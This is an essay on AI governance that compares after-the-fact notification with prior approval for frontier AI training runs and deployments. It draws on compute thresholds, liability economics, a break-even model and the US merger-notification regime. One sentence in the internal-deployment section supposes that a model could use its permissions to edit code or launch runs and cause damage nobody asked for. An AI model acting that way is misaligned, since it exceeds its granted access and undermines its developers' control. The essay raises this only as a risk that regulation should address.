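# After-the-fact notification and prior approval as ways to oversee AI training runs and deployments

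## What governments can ask of AI developers, and when

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and governments have begun to ask how closely to oversee two decisions these companies make repeatedly. One is to start a training run, the computation that produces a model from data, and the other is to deploy the model, or put it to use. A rule can apply before the decision (ex ante) or after it (ex post). Under post-hoc notification, the developer can act without permission and tells the authorities afterwards, often only when something has gone wrong. Prior approval makes it unlawful for the developer to act until an agency approves.

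Regulators of medicines and aircraft have required prior approval for decades, and competition authorities use a milder version for large mergers. AI law so far leans towards notification. The European Union, California and New York require reports about frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time, though US federal officials have also examined some models before release. How much any such rule can achieve depends on when it applies in a model's life, because regulators can generally learn more about a model at later stages but prevent less.

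### One model from plan to withdrawal

Suppose a company plans a model that will take 2 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Before training starts, it has a budget, a design and reserved chips, but no model. The government could learn how much computation the company intends to use, which abilities it expects the model to have, how it will protect the model from theft and which tests it will run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting oversight at this stage. Companies would at first only notify the government of planned runs. Later they would submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, and they might eventually need approval before starting, as companies do for rocket launches. Stopping the project at this stage costs the company least, but the government would have to rely entirely on forecasts to decide whether to do so.

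New York already requires large developers to file a statement before they develop or deploy a frontier model in the state. The filing identifies the developer but gives no information about its particular systems (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*).

Once the run starts, an agency could track how much computation it has used and test results from checkpoints, the copies of the model that engineers save along the way. The agency could order a halt, but the company would lose what it had already spent. From this point on, the model could also be stolen. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for AI licensing that borrows from US aircraft certification, notes that a trained model amounts to a single computer file, and that a thief who copies it gains nearly everything the developer paid for. This is its main reason for proposing that approval be required before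 training as well as before deployment, since an agency that first checked security just before release would be too late to prevent an earlier theft.

Companies will probably use their most advanced AI systems internally before anyone else does, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). Kwon and Casper call this internal deployment. They explain that, unlike customers, staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. The model may also have permission to edit experimental code, call on other AI systems or launch training runs. Harm can therefore begin before release, if an employee misuses the unrestricted version or the model uses its permissions to do damage that nobody asked for.

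A regulator can learn about a product on the market without the developer's help, because users complain and researchers test it, but it can learn almost nothing this way about a system's internal use. The government could still ask the developer to report that the system exists, what it can do and what permissions it has. It could also, in principle, stop all internal use, since the developer holds every copy that hasn't been stolen. California and New York ask large developers for confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues for more specific reporting to both regulators and the public, because existing rules leave open what such disclosures should contain.

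Deciding when to intervene is harder. Kwon and Casper observe that a model can gradually go from being an experiment to being relied on daily without any event that people would recognise as deployment. A prior-approval rule needs an event to trigger it. Both state laws call for a review of risks before a company uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines "extensively". A 2025 federal bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment would not cover a model used only internally.

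Next, the company gives a few chosen customers access to the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual, gated and hosted release among the strategies that may suit different levels of risk. This stage gives an agency the best combination of information and control. It can see test results for the finished model and the first evidence of how outsiders use it, and it can still limit the model to those customers or end their access.

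Regulators need to distinguish two kinds of public release. In a hosted release, customers use the model on the developer's computers, and the developer can switch the service off. In an open-weights release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and retrain it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) therefore treats training, the release of weights and hosted access as three points at which a government might require a licence.

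Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. An agency that later changes its mind can't solve the problem by giving orders to one company, because strangers in many countries have copies. The agency also learns less about how the model is used. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers of open models may not know how people use them. The OECD's *Licensing and Permitting*, guidance from an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, would reserve prior approval for activities whose potential damage is both significant and irreversible, and which governments cannot regulate effectively afterwards. Publishing weights is always irreversible, but whether the damage would be significant depends on the model, so someone has to judge that before publication, while the release can still be stopped.

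Hosted models keep changing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that developers update models' weights almost weekly, so a model approved in March may be quite different by June. According to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), EU guidance treats the original developer's later work as part of the same model's life, which starts with the large pre-training run. This avoids having to reclassify the model every week. But under the EU's code of practice, the developer decides when a change is big enough to report. Kwon and Casper worry that small changes, each of which a company can honestly call immaterial, could add up to a significant one. An agency could block an update or order a return to the previous version if it learned of the change in time.

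Finally, the company retires the model, or an agency orders it to. The record is most complete at this stage because it includes incidents and complaints as well as test scores. However, withdrawing the model can prevent only future harm. Businesses may also have built products on it, so withdrawal hurts more people than refusing its release would have.

### Compute thresholds

Governments don't want a filing from every student who trains a small model, so the law needs a threshold. Bommasani and colleagues, whose study California's governor requested, define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a set value and gives closer scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. The usual quantity is training compute, the number of floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) in the training run. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for models with "systemic risk"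 at 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's executive order of 2023, since rescinded, used 10²⁶. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10²³ as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose at all.

Compute is a popular basis for regulation largely because a company can estimate it before training, since it has to budget for it. The company can measure a model's capabilities only once the model exists, and its effect on the public only after deployment. Regulators therefore have little else on which to base a duty that applies before training, apart from facts about the company such as its headcount. Bommasani and colleagues advise against using such facts, because a small firm can build an influential model and a large one in another industry may only be trying out the technology.

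Compute is a crude measure of danger. Better algorithms can produce the same ability with fewer operations, and the amount of compute doesn't show who will use the model or how. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing thresholds and finds that all of them count training compute and none attaches a duty to inference, the computation a model performs when it answers, although extra inference can give a smaller model frontier abilities. Fixed thresholds also become outdated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute doubles roughly every six months. At that rate, a threshold set at today's frontier would be one-sixteenth of the frontier level in two years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that any fixed threshold will capture more models each year, and that the yearly increase will itself grow. Developers also report the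 compute figures themselves, and no regime that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* examines has an independent technical way to check them.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute works best as an easy first filter, followed by a closer look. The filter is crude, so it can catch harmless models. That mistake wastes an afternoon if the developer only has to file a short notice, but it can delay the model for months if the developer needs approval.

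If the hypothetical run proceeds at an even pace, the company passes 10²⁵ operations on day 5 and 10²⁶ on day 50. *Article 52* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will meet it. If the company didn't foresee meeting the threshold, it would have until day 19. But if it booked its chips in advance, it already knew the run's total, so its two weeks may run out before training starts.

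### Four duties and a separate power

Post-hoc notification, the weakest duty, requires a company to tell the authorities about an act or incident after it has happened. California allows 15 days for most reports of a "critical safety incident", a category of serious event defined by statute, and New York allows 72 hours. Prior notice requires the company to tell the authorities before it acts, but not to wait for an answer. If there is also a waiting period, the company may not act until the period ends, and may then go ahead unless the agency has objected. Under prior approval, the company may not act until the agency approves, however long that takes. The OECD describes this as a "go or don't go" process, and according to *Certified Safe*, approval usually depends on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety.

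Three questions separate these duties. May the developer act before the agency replies? What does the agency's silence mean? Who must prove what?

| Duty | Act before a reply? | Meaning of silence | Usual burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc notification | Yes, the report follows the act | No legal effect | The agency must show a breach or a danger |
| Prior notice | Yes, after sending the notice | The developer may carry on | The agency must show a reason to intervene |
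| Notice with a waiting period | No, until the period ends | Permission, once the period ends | The agency must find grounds to object in time |
| Prior approval | No | Refusal | The developer must show that the model meets the standard |

*The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016), a study of permits in US administrative law, draws the main distinction between activities that are "permitted until prohibited" and those that are "prohibited until permitted". A waiting period prohibits an activity at first, then permits it automatically when the period ends. If the agency is short of staff and falls behind, developers can therefore go ahead without review, whereas under prior approval they would have to wait.

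A law can put the burden of proof on developers without making them wait to train. Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a company can train a model without the Commission's prior approval. If the model crosses the threshold, the company has to show why it should not carry the "systemic risk" label, and the label stays if the Commission rejects its arguments.

A withdrawal power is the legal authority to stop or reverse an act that has already begun, and it can be added to any of the four. Biber and Ruhl describe notice-of-intent systems, which combine prior notice with a power to stop: an applicant tells the agency about a project and proceeds unless the agency halts it. EU law has a similar combination for AI. *Article 93* of the AI Act (European Commission) allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does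 the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that such requests are backed by fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, under powers that took effect in August 2026. Agencies that approve products in advance also want this power. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft designs before sale but still grounded the Boeing 737-9 MAX in 2024.

*Certified Safe* goes further and claims that a regulator able to force a recall controls release decisions in practice, and so is effectively an approval regulator. This is partly right, since a developer that expects a recall will ask the agency's opinion first. But the paper overlooks the differences shown in the table's last two columns. If the agency has only a recall power, the developer can still proceed when the agency says nothing, and the agency has to notice the problem and build the case. The equivalence fails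 altogether for open weights, which cannot be recalled once released.

The name or legal form of an arrangement does not always show which category it belongs to. A safety report that a developer publishes on release day is post-hoc notification, even if the statute makes it a condition of release, because no agency can react before the model is in use. A "voluntary" review that no firm dares refuse is prior approval if firms hold their models back until the agency answers, and a waiting period if they feel free to proceed after a set time. A permit that the agency can revoke at will combines prior approval with an unlimited withdrawal power, so the agency can stop the holder at any time from the day the permit is issued.

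Real law tends to stop short of these extremes. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but Christoph notes that companies that decline to sign it can expect more requests for information. In the United States, the *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, generally entitles a licence holder to written notice and a chance to comply before an agency starts revocation proceedings. It makes exceptions for wilful conduct and where public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. An agency that wanted to withdraw a dangerous AI model quickly would presumably rely on the safety exception.

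An agency with the power to refuse approval will sometimes approve a dangerous model, or block or delay a safe one. A system that requires only notification never blocks a safe model, but it lets every dangerous one through until someone notices the danger. An agency can correct a mistaken refusal by approving the model later, but this doesn't recover the benefits lost to the delay. It can reverse a mistaken approval only while someone still controls the copies of the model.

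Four counts decide how notification and prior approval compare:

- What the regulator learns: which facts about a model reach the agency, and how early.
- What the rule discourages: useful work, or candour about problems, that it deters without forbidding, known as its chilling effect.
- How easily developers avoid it: the ways to stay outside the rule, or to satisfy its wording and defeat its purpose.
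- What it demands of an agency: the people, expertise, money and speed that the rule needs in order to work.

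## When checking beforehand beats responding afterwards

Whether reviewing every frontier model before release is worthwhile depends mostly on how much damage a dangerous model would do before anyone stopped it. Economists have studied this choice for decades, usually for factories or medicines. They tend to compare safety regulation, which makes firms meet a standard before they act, with liability, which makes them pay for harm afterwards. Liability isn't the same as after-the-fact notification, but notification can only work as well as the responses that follow it, such as a lawsuit, a fine or an order to withdraw the model.

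### Shavell's four determinants

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983; final version 1984) set out the standard way to compare liability and regulation. The choice depends on whether firms or the government know more about the risk, whether a firm could pay for the harm it did, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. Shavell thought that real legal systems roughly follow this logic, since they leave typical accidents mainly to the courts and directly regulate serious hazards to health and the environment.

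A companion paper, Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, models most of this mathematically. Suppose a firm could cause harm h, owns assets worth y, and has a chance q of being sued if the harm occurs. Its expected bill for an accident is q × min(h, y), and it takes only the precautions that this amount justifies. A developer with $50 billion in assets and a 50% chance of being sued over a $1 trillion disaster would therefore be as careful as if the disaster could cost only $25 billion.

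**Knowledge.** In Shavell's model, each firm knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only how that potential harm is distributed across firms, so it sets one standard to suit the average. Safer firms then spend too much on precautions, and more dangerous ones too little. AI developers know more than any agency about how they trained a model and how it did in tests, but they may not know how dangerous it is. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, a commentary from the US think tank AEI, argues that if developers with full access to their own models cannot predict how those models will fail, it is unclear how a government could certify a model as safe. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that no advance assessment can reliably anticipate harms that emerge only in real use, and that the law should put more weight on liability.

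These are good reasons to expect reviews to miss things, but weaker reasons to prefer liability, which deters a developer only from harms it can foresee. If nobody can foresee a harm, a lawsuit may compensate the victims but won't make anyone more careful beforehand. The government may also know things that developers don't. Shavell extends the model to a risk factor that only the regulator can see, and finds that regulation can then correct for firms' underestimates of risk. For AI, an obvious candidate is secret intelligence about who is trying to misuse models.

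The largest developers can easily pay for the harm from a defamatory answer or a botched customer order, but a catastrophe could cost more than any of them is worth. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether frontier AI companies will be "judgment-proof", meaning unable to pay what a court awards, and whether the industry is too big to fail. A firm that expects a government rescue has less reason to be careful, however rich it is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a penalty for causing human extinction is useless because nobody would be left to pay or collect it. The paper would instead penalise earlier conduct, such as deploying an unsafe system without independent safety certification, which in practice means requiring prior approval and fining developers who deploy without it.

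A developer can escape being sued if victims can't trace the harm to its model. Tracing is fairly easy when a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice and the company has kept the conversation, but much harder when criminals plan an attack with an open-weights model on their own computers. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), from the Institute for Law & AI, adds that some victims can't afford lawyers, and that some harms are large in total but too small for any one person to sue over. Courts could make up for the missed cases by multiplying damages, so that a firm held liable for only one in four of the harms it causes pays four times the damages for that one. But larger awards are more likely to exceed what the firm owns.

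**Administrative cost.** Courts act only after something goes wrong, whereas a review takes staff time whether or not the model is dangerous. If 2 percent of models are dangerous, the agency reviews 50 models, on average, for each dangerous one. That would be a strong objection to reviewing every AI product, but it matters less for frontier models, because few companies build them and a catastrophe would cost far more than an agency's budget.

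In Shavell's model, it is usually best to use regulation and liability together. The regulator can set a lower minimum standard than it would without liability, and the threat of lawsuits pushes riskier firms to exceed it. But if lawsuits are unlikely enough, or firms' assets are small enough relative to the harm, no firm does more than the minimum and liability adds nothing. For AI, courts and after-the-fact reports can probably handle most everyday harms from chatbots, but they would do little to prevent a disaster that bankrupted the developer or that nobody could trace. The case for rules in advance is much stronger for such disasters.

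Even then, rules set in advance need not require prior approval. A law could require certain precautions and let developers proceed without asking, subject to inspection. Whether the agency should also delay each model while it checks depends on the benefits and drawbacks of doing so, and a simple calculation helps show which factors matter.

### A break-even calculation

The calculation compares reviewing models before release with allowing every release and withdrawing the dangerous models later. The values below are illustrative.

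| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a model is dangerous | 2% |
| s | Share of dangerous models that the review catches | 50% |
| H | Harm that a dangerous model does before withdrawal | To be found |
| b | Benefit lost for each week of waiting | $50 million |
| T | Length of the review | 4 weeks |
| f | Share of safe models that the agency wrongly refuses | 1% |
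| V | Loss from one wrongful refusal | $2 billion |

Review beats response when

p·s·H > b·T + (1 − p)·f·V

The left side is the harm a review is expected to prevent, which depends on both the model being dangerous and the reviewers noticing the danger. The right side is the burden of the review, which delays every model and carries a small risk of wrongly refusing a safe one.

With these numbers, waiting costs $200 million per model and wrongful refusals add about $20 million. The review stops a dangerous model 1 percent of the time. It therefore pays for itself only if H is more than about $22 billion. Changing one value at a time gives very different answers:

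| Change from the illustrative values | Break-even H |
|---|---|
| None | $22 billion |
| Review catches 10% of dangerous models | $110 billion |
| Review catches 90% | $12 billion |
| 0.2% of models are dangerous | $220 billion |
| 10% are dangerous | $4.4 billion |
| Review takes 1 week | $7 billion |
| Review takes 12 weeks | $62 billion |

A review that misses most dangerous models is hard to justify because it still delays every model. Speed matters nearly as much as how many dangerous models the review catches. Delay accounts for about nine-tenths of the cost in the basic case, and a one-week review that caught only 16 percent of dangerous models would have the same break-even point as a four-week review that caught half. An agency that can't run every test should probably start with the ones that find the most problems per day.

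H depends on how quickly harm builds up and how long it takes to stop. If a dangerous model does $1 billion of damage a week, a review is worthwhile only if the model would otherwise stay in use for at least 22 weeks. At $5 billion a week, the threshold is a little over four weeks. *Mapping AI Policy* contrasts fast harms, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a fake video in the last days of an election, with slow ones, such as a gradual loss of trust in information. It suggests that fast harms may need prevention because a remedy would come too late. Slow harms can also become very large, since people may take years to notice them, but a four-week review is unlikely to detect them either, so a high H comes with a low s. Prior review is most useful for harms that would arrive quickly and that testers can look for in advance.

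Publishing a model's weights changes the calculation more than anything else. Suppose a hosted model does $1 billion of harm a week and the developer switches it off after six weeks. H is $6 billion, well below the break-even point, so skipping the review would have been better. If the developer had published the weights and the harm had gone on for two years until people found defences, H would be $104 billion, almost five times the break-even point, so the review would have been worthwhile.

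This assumes that refusing the release would have prevented the harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines the possibility that dangerous people would get an equivalent elsewhere, by stealing a model, copying its behaviour or downloading a rival's. In the paper's baseline, a sophisticated attacker takes about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a restricted model, while a typical defender, such as a volunteer who maintains widely used software, takes about 1.43 years. After one year, the attacker would have a 39 percent chance of still lacking the capability and the defender a 50 percent chance, so the restriction would be holding back defenders more than its main targets.

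Commey doesn't conclude that developers should therefore publish. Restriction also stops amateurs, who have few other ways to get such a model, and publication can cause irreversible losses. Each of the four release policies that Commey compares, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted weights, is best under some assumptions, and how often each is best depends heavily on the ranges chosen for the inputs. In the break-even calculation, H should include only harm that would not have happened anyway. For example, an agency that blocks one model while a foreign rival publishes its equal a month later has prevented about a month of harm.

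The inequality also counts every dollar equally, regardless of who loses it. *Mapping AI Policy* points out that developers pay the costs of preventive rules at first and usually pass them on to customers, while the costs of waiting for harm fall first on its victims. A government might reasonably pay more than $1 to prevent $1 of harm to people who would never have received compensation.

Uncertainty about p matters less when the agency has to treat all models alike. Suppose half of all models have a 0.2 percent chance of being dangerous and half have a 3.8 percent chance. The average is still 2 percent, so reviewing all of them still breaks even at $22 billion. But if the agency could cheaply tell the two groups apart, the break-even point would be about $220 billion for the safer half and less than $12 billion for the riskier half. For any H between these two break-even points, it should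 review only the riskier half. This is the economic argument for a filter such as a compute threshold, though it works only if the filter tracks danger reasonably well.

A more serious omission is deterrence. The inequality treats p as fixed, but developers can lower it by looking for problems early, and the rules affect whether they do. A developer that expects a review may test more so as to pass, or test less because it expects the agency to find any faults. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, find that strong enforcement after release can discourage firms from investigating their own products.

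In Figueroa and colleagues' model, a firm divides its resources between developing a product and investigating the harm it might do. The regulator can act only after the product is on the market, when it can investigate, impose a fine if it has proof of harm, or try to ban the product without proof. When these powers are designed so that the regulator makes efficient decisions, the firm does not investigate harm at all. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, so discovering harm would only get the firm fined. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans such products, which gives the firm a reason to produce evidence, but the fine for known harm is then so high that the firm makes no profit from staying on the market.

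The government has to make its own decisions somewhat worse to get firms to look for harm, for example by capping fines when the expected harm is large or by allowing bans without proof when it is small. This theoretical model applies to products that firms can't easily modify once they know about the harm, and it assumes that whatever a firm finds becomes public. Developers have a better reason to look for faults in an AI model they host, because they can often repair it, but they can't repair the copies of an open model.

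### The value of waiting

The break-even calculation treats release as a choice to make once, on the information available. Some decisions are better left until later, even when acting now looks worthwhile. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made this argument about wilderness. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still develop it next year, but it can't undo the development. If it may learn more about what the valley is worth, preserving it has an extra value that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. Economists call this quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and notes that it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

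Suppose the developer of the illustrative model wants to publish its weights. If the model is safe, publication is worth $2 billion. There is a 2 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case publication does $50 billion of permanent harm. Publishing today has an expected value of $960 million, so it would pass a simple cost-benefit test. Now suppose that four weeks of testing, at the usual cost of $200 million, would reveal for certain whether the model is safe. The developer would then publish only a safe model, raising the expected value by $800 million to $1.76 billion.

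The result depends on learning something during the four weeks. If the tests were uninformative, the delay would waste $200 million. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stresses that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. But sometimes people can learn only by acting. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities where evidence appears only after a firm goes ahead and undoing the activity is costly. They work out when a regulator should promise in advance not to reopen its decision.

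AI developers can test whether a finished model helps with weapons or hacking before they release it, but they discover many other problems only when large numbers of people use it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as saying that the only appropriate way to address AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". The paper also describes two economic models that reach opposite conclusions about how fast to adopt AI. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, uncertainty about disasters resolves over time, which favours slower adoption. In Gans's model, society learns about AI's harms by using it, which may favour faster adoption as long as people can reverse it.

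Guerreiro and colleagues propose a way to learn from use without releasing an AI system to everyone. The regulator either approves the system or requires a trial, and decides how many people may take part. After the trial, it either permits full release or withdraws the system. In their model, this produces the best possible outcome for society, whereas charging developers for the damage they cause does not, because developers expect their products to do less harm than everyone else does. A developer that expects little harm also expects a small bill, so the charge has too little influence on its decisions about testing and release. The regulator can't adjust the charge to correct for this because it can't observe what the developer believes.

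Their conclusion depends on society being right about the risk, since they use society's beliefs to measure the best outcome. If the developers' optimism was justified, the same policy would be too cautious. They also assume that withdrawal after the trial ends the harm completely. That is fair for a small trial of a hosted model, but a trial of open weights could never be small, because any participant could pass on a copy.

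A limited release can also reduce harm directly by giving defenders time to prepare. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a contest between a defender and an attacker who both use AI, and applies the analysis to Anthropic's AI model Mythos Preview. In this analysis, giving defenders the new model first, while attackers were still one generation behind, worked better than immediate public release across the range of costs examined.

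The break-even inequality leaves out this benefit because it counts every week of waiting as a pure loss. But a waiting period for AI models could achieve little if the organisations with early access had no strong reason to act on it. In Gans (2026), *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for weaknesses, and the bank gets access to a new AI model first. How much it does with the extra time depends on how much it would have to pay for a breach. Making the bank pay in full isn't always best, because an attacker who expects the bank to repair its software will hurry to strike first, and the bank's extra spending can then exceed the harm it prevents. A longer head start makes greater liability more useful, since the bank can do more of its work before the attacker gets access.

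### Combining approval, withdrawal and liability

Governments often use both prior approval and later response. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, ask how to combine approval before sale, orders to withdraw afterwards and liability for harm. Their model follows one product whose value to society is uncertain. The firm pays for tests, and everyone sees the results and updates their estimate of the chance that the product is good. If the estimate falls far enough, the firm gives up. If it rises far enough, the product goes on sale. People continue to learn about the product in use, and it comes off the market if what they learn is bad enough.

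The firm earns the same profit from a good product as from a bad one, so without regulation it would skip the tests, start selling at once and never stop. If the firm received the whole benefit of a good product, the government could solve this problem through liability alone, by making the firm pay for all the harm of a bad one. But good products often benefit people who don't pay for them, as when a vaccine protects a customer's neighbours. A firm that pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit gives up on testing too early and withdraws products too readily. Henry and colleagues therefore recommend setting damages below the full harm in such cases.

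A firm would do more testing if an agency could order it to withdraw than if it had to pay damages, even if the government set damages at a level that made the firm withdraw at exactly the same point. With withdrawal orders alone, the firm wouldn't pay damages before it withdrew, so it would have more to gain from reaching the market.

Approval lets the agency decide when a product may go on sale, but the firm still decides how long to continue testing before it gives up. The best combination of approval and liability depends on how much a good product benefits outsiders. If the benefit is small, firms tend to keep testing doubtful products for too long, so the agency should set the approval and withdrawal standards at their ideal levels and use liability to discourage the excess testing. If the benefit is large, firms give up too soon, so the government should drop liability and make both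 standards more lenient than it would if it ran the tests itself.

Henry and colleagues see roughly this pattern in practice. Medicines greatly benefit public health, and their makers face long trials but rarely pay damages. Aircraft makers face quicker approval and a greater threat of lawsuits. The Boeing 737 MAX took 394 days from first flight to certification, and a government audit found that one manufacturer had approved about 90 percent of the design decisions for its own aircraft. They take this as evidence that regulators are lenient for good reasons, but the evidence would look much the same if regulators were short of staff or too close to the industry. The paper assumes that agencies serve the public, though it acknowledges that firms can capture them.

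Frontier AI plausibly belongs with the products that have large outside benefits, since developers collect only part of the value that better software or medical research brings to everyone else. In the model, the best policy for such products is lenient approval, a power to withdraw them and no liability. That may be sensible for a hosted AI system whose harms are modest and build up gradually. But the policy depends on harm stopping when the product leaves the market, which isn't true of open weights, so an agency should demand stronger evidence before approving their release. Everyone in the model also sees the test results, whereas AI developers run many of their tests in private. If a developer can hide bad results, an agency with lenient standards will approve more dangerous AI systems than the theory predicts.

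## Merger control as notice followed by a waiting period

Until the 1970s, American companies could merge first and deal with any lawsuit afterwards. Since 1978, those planning a large merger have had to notify the government and then wait for a fixed period. The evidence on what this achieves is unusually good because Congress later exempted many deals, which let economists see how companies responded.

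### From lawsuits to advance notice

In 1957 El Paso Natural Gas, a pipeline company, bought Pacific Northwest Pipeline, a potential rival. The government sued, and in 1964 the Supreme Court held the merger unlawful and called for the acquired business to be sold without delay. Eight years later, in *United States v. El Paso Natural Gas Company* (1972), the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado was still choosing a buyer. The dispute lasted 17 years and reached the Supreme Court seven times, according to figures quoted in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (Stapp, 2019).

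Other companies had good reason to copy El Paso. William Baer, a former Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official, recalled that firms had strong incentives to complete suspect deals quickly and quietly, then drag out the litigation. Lawyers called these deals "midnight mergers". According to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, courts often would not unwind a merger even when the government proved it was illegal, and the loss of competition continued to harm customers.

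Officials also struggled to find out about mergers. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* quotes Senator Philip Hart's 1975 complaint that the agencies could learn of pending deals only by reading the press. The government might miss a deal that the *Wall Street Journal* didn't report. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 dealt with both problems by making companies report large mergers before completing them.

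Undoing a completed merger is still difficult. *In the Shadow of Antitrust Enforcement* (Brand, Garmon and Rosenbaum, 2023) describes how the FTC challenged a completed hospital merger in the Chicago suburbs, using evidence that prices had risen. The FTC won, but in 2007, seven years after the merger, it chose not to split up the hospitals and instead ordered them to negotiate separately with insurers.

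### From filing to court

The Act applies to deals above a size threshold, which rises with the economy and is now about $134 million. Some deals above the threshold are exempt, depending on the size of the companies and the type of transaction. The buyer and seller usually both file forms with the FTC and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice, but only one of them investigates each deal. The companies then wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer or a bankruptcy sale. The agencies can end the wait early. If they do nothing, the companies may complete the deal when the wait ends.

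An agency that wants more information can issue a "second request", a demand for documents and data that extends the wait. Once both companies have substantially complied, the agency usually has another 30 days. If it takes no action in that time, the companies may go ahead with the merger. The length of a difficult review therefore depends heavily on how quickly the companies respond.

The agency has to go to court to block a deal against the companies' wishes. In August 2025 the FTC challenged Edwards Lifesciences' $945 million purchase of JenaValve, which would have combined the only two companies running clinical trials of a device for a potentially fatal heart condition. A judge barred the companies from completing the deal, and they abandoned it. A court ruled against the FTC's challenge to GTCR's purchase of Surmodics, a maker of coatings for medical devices, but the challenge prompted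 the companies to sell part of a competing business.

In the year to September 2025, very few deals got as far as a second request:

| Stage | Number | Share of reviewable deals |
|---|---|---|
| Deals reported | 2,006 | |
| Deals open to a second request | 1,944 | 100% |
| Initial investigations | 189 | 9.7% |
| Second requests | 41 | 2.1% |
| Enforcement actions made public that year | 18 | |

The 18 actions include some against deals reported in earlier years and two against unreported deals. Only five began as contested lawsuits. In the other 13, the companies settled, restructured the deal or abandoned it. Most of the agencies' influence therefore comes from the threat of a lawsuit, which companies want to avoid because of the delay and expense.

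The agencies examine the largest deals most closely. They issued second requests for four of the 19 deals worth more than $10 billion and for none of the 61 worth between $100 million and $150 million.

When the agencies are busy, more deals go through without a close look. Reported deals more than doubled from 1,637 in fiscal 2020 to 3,520 in 2021, but second requests rose only from 48 to 66, so the share of deals receiving one fell from 3.0 to 1.9 percent. The extra deals may have been unusually harmless, but if the agencies were short of staff, the law did not extend their deadlines.

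### The dispute over the filing form

An agency with 30 days to choose which deals to investigate depends on what companies put in their merger notification forms. In February 2025 the FTC replaced its nearly 50-year-old form with one that required more documents and written explanations. The FTC itself said the new form more than tripled the time and expense of filing, according to the National Law Review's *District Court Vacates Rule Substantially Revising HSR Premerger Notification Form* (2026).

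The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, sued over the new form, and a federal court in Texas struck it down in February 2026. The Act lets the FTC require only information that is "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether a deal is lawful. The court held that the form failed this test and that its costs exceeded its benefits, according to Thompson Hine's *Antitrust MonTHly February 2026* (2026). The FTC appealed, arguing that the judge had wrongly demanded an example of a harmful merger that the extra information would have prevented, as WilmerHale explains in *A Very Merry [Un]birthday to the New HSR Form* (2026). The old form returned because the appeals court refused to keep the new one in force during the appeal, according to Katten's *FTC Reverts to Prior HSR Form After Fifth Circuit Denies Stay*. The appeal was still pending when the FTC published its annual report in July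 2026, and the agency was considering a new rule whatever the outcome.

An AI agency could easily face the same demand for proof. Until it has collected detailed notices, it can't show which dangerous models they would reveal. A legislature could reduce this risk by specifying in the statute what a notice must contain, such as test results and security measures, but it would then have to amend the statute as testing methods changed.

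### When Congress exempted smaller deals

In 2001 Congress raised the main threshold for notifying mergers from $15 million to $50 million. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) used the change to test whether notification had been deterring mergers between competitors.

Wollmann's online appendix (2018) compares yearly averages for 1994 to 2000 with those for 2002 to 2011. Notifications of the newly exempt deals fell from 1,732 to five, and investigations of them fell from about 160 to 12. Investigations of larger deals fell much less, from 286 to 250. The agencies could still sue over the exempt deals, since the law on which mergers were illegal hadn't changed, but they had mostly stopped investigating them.

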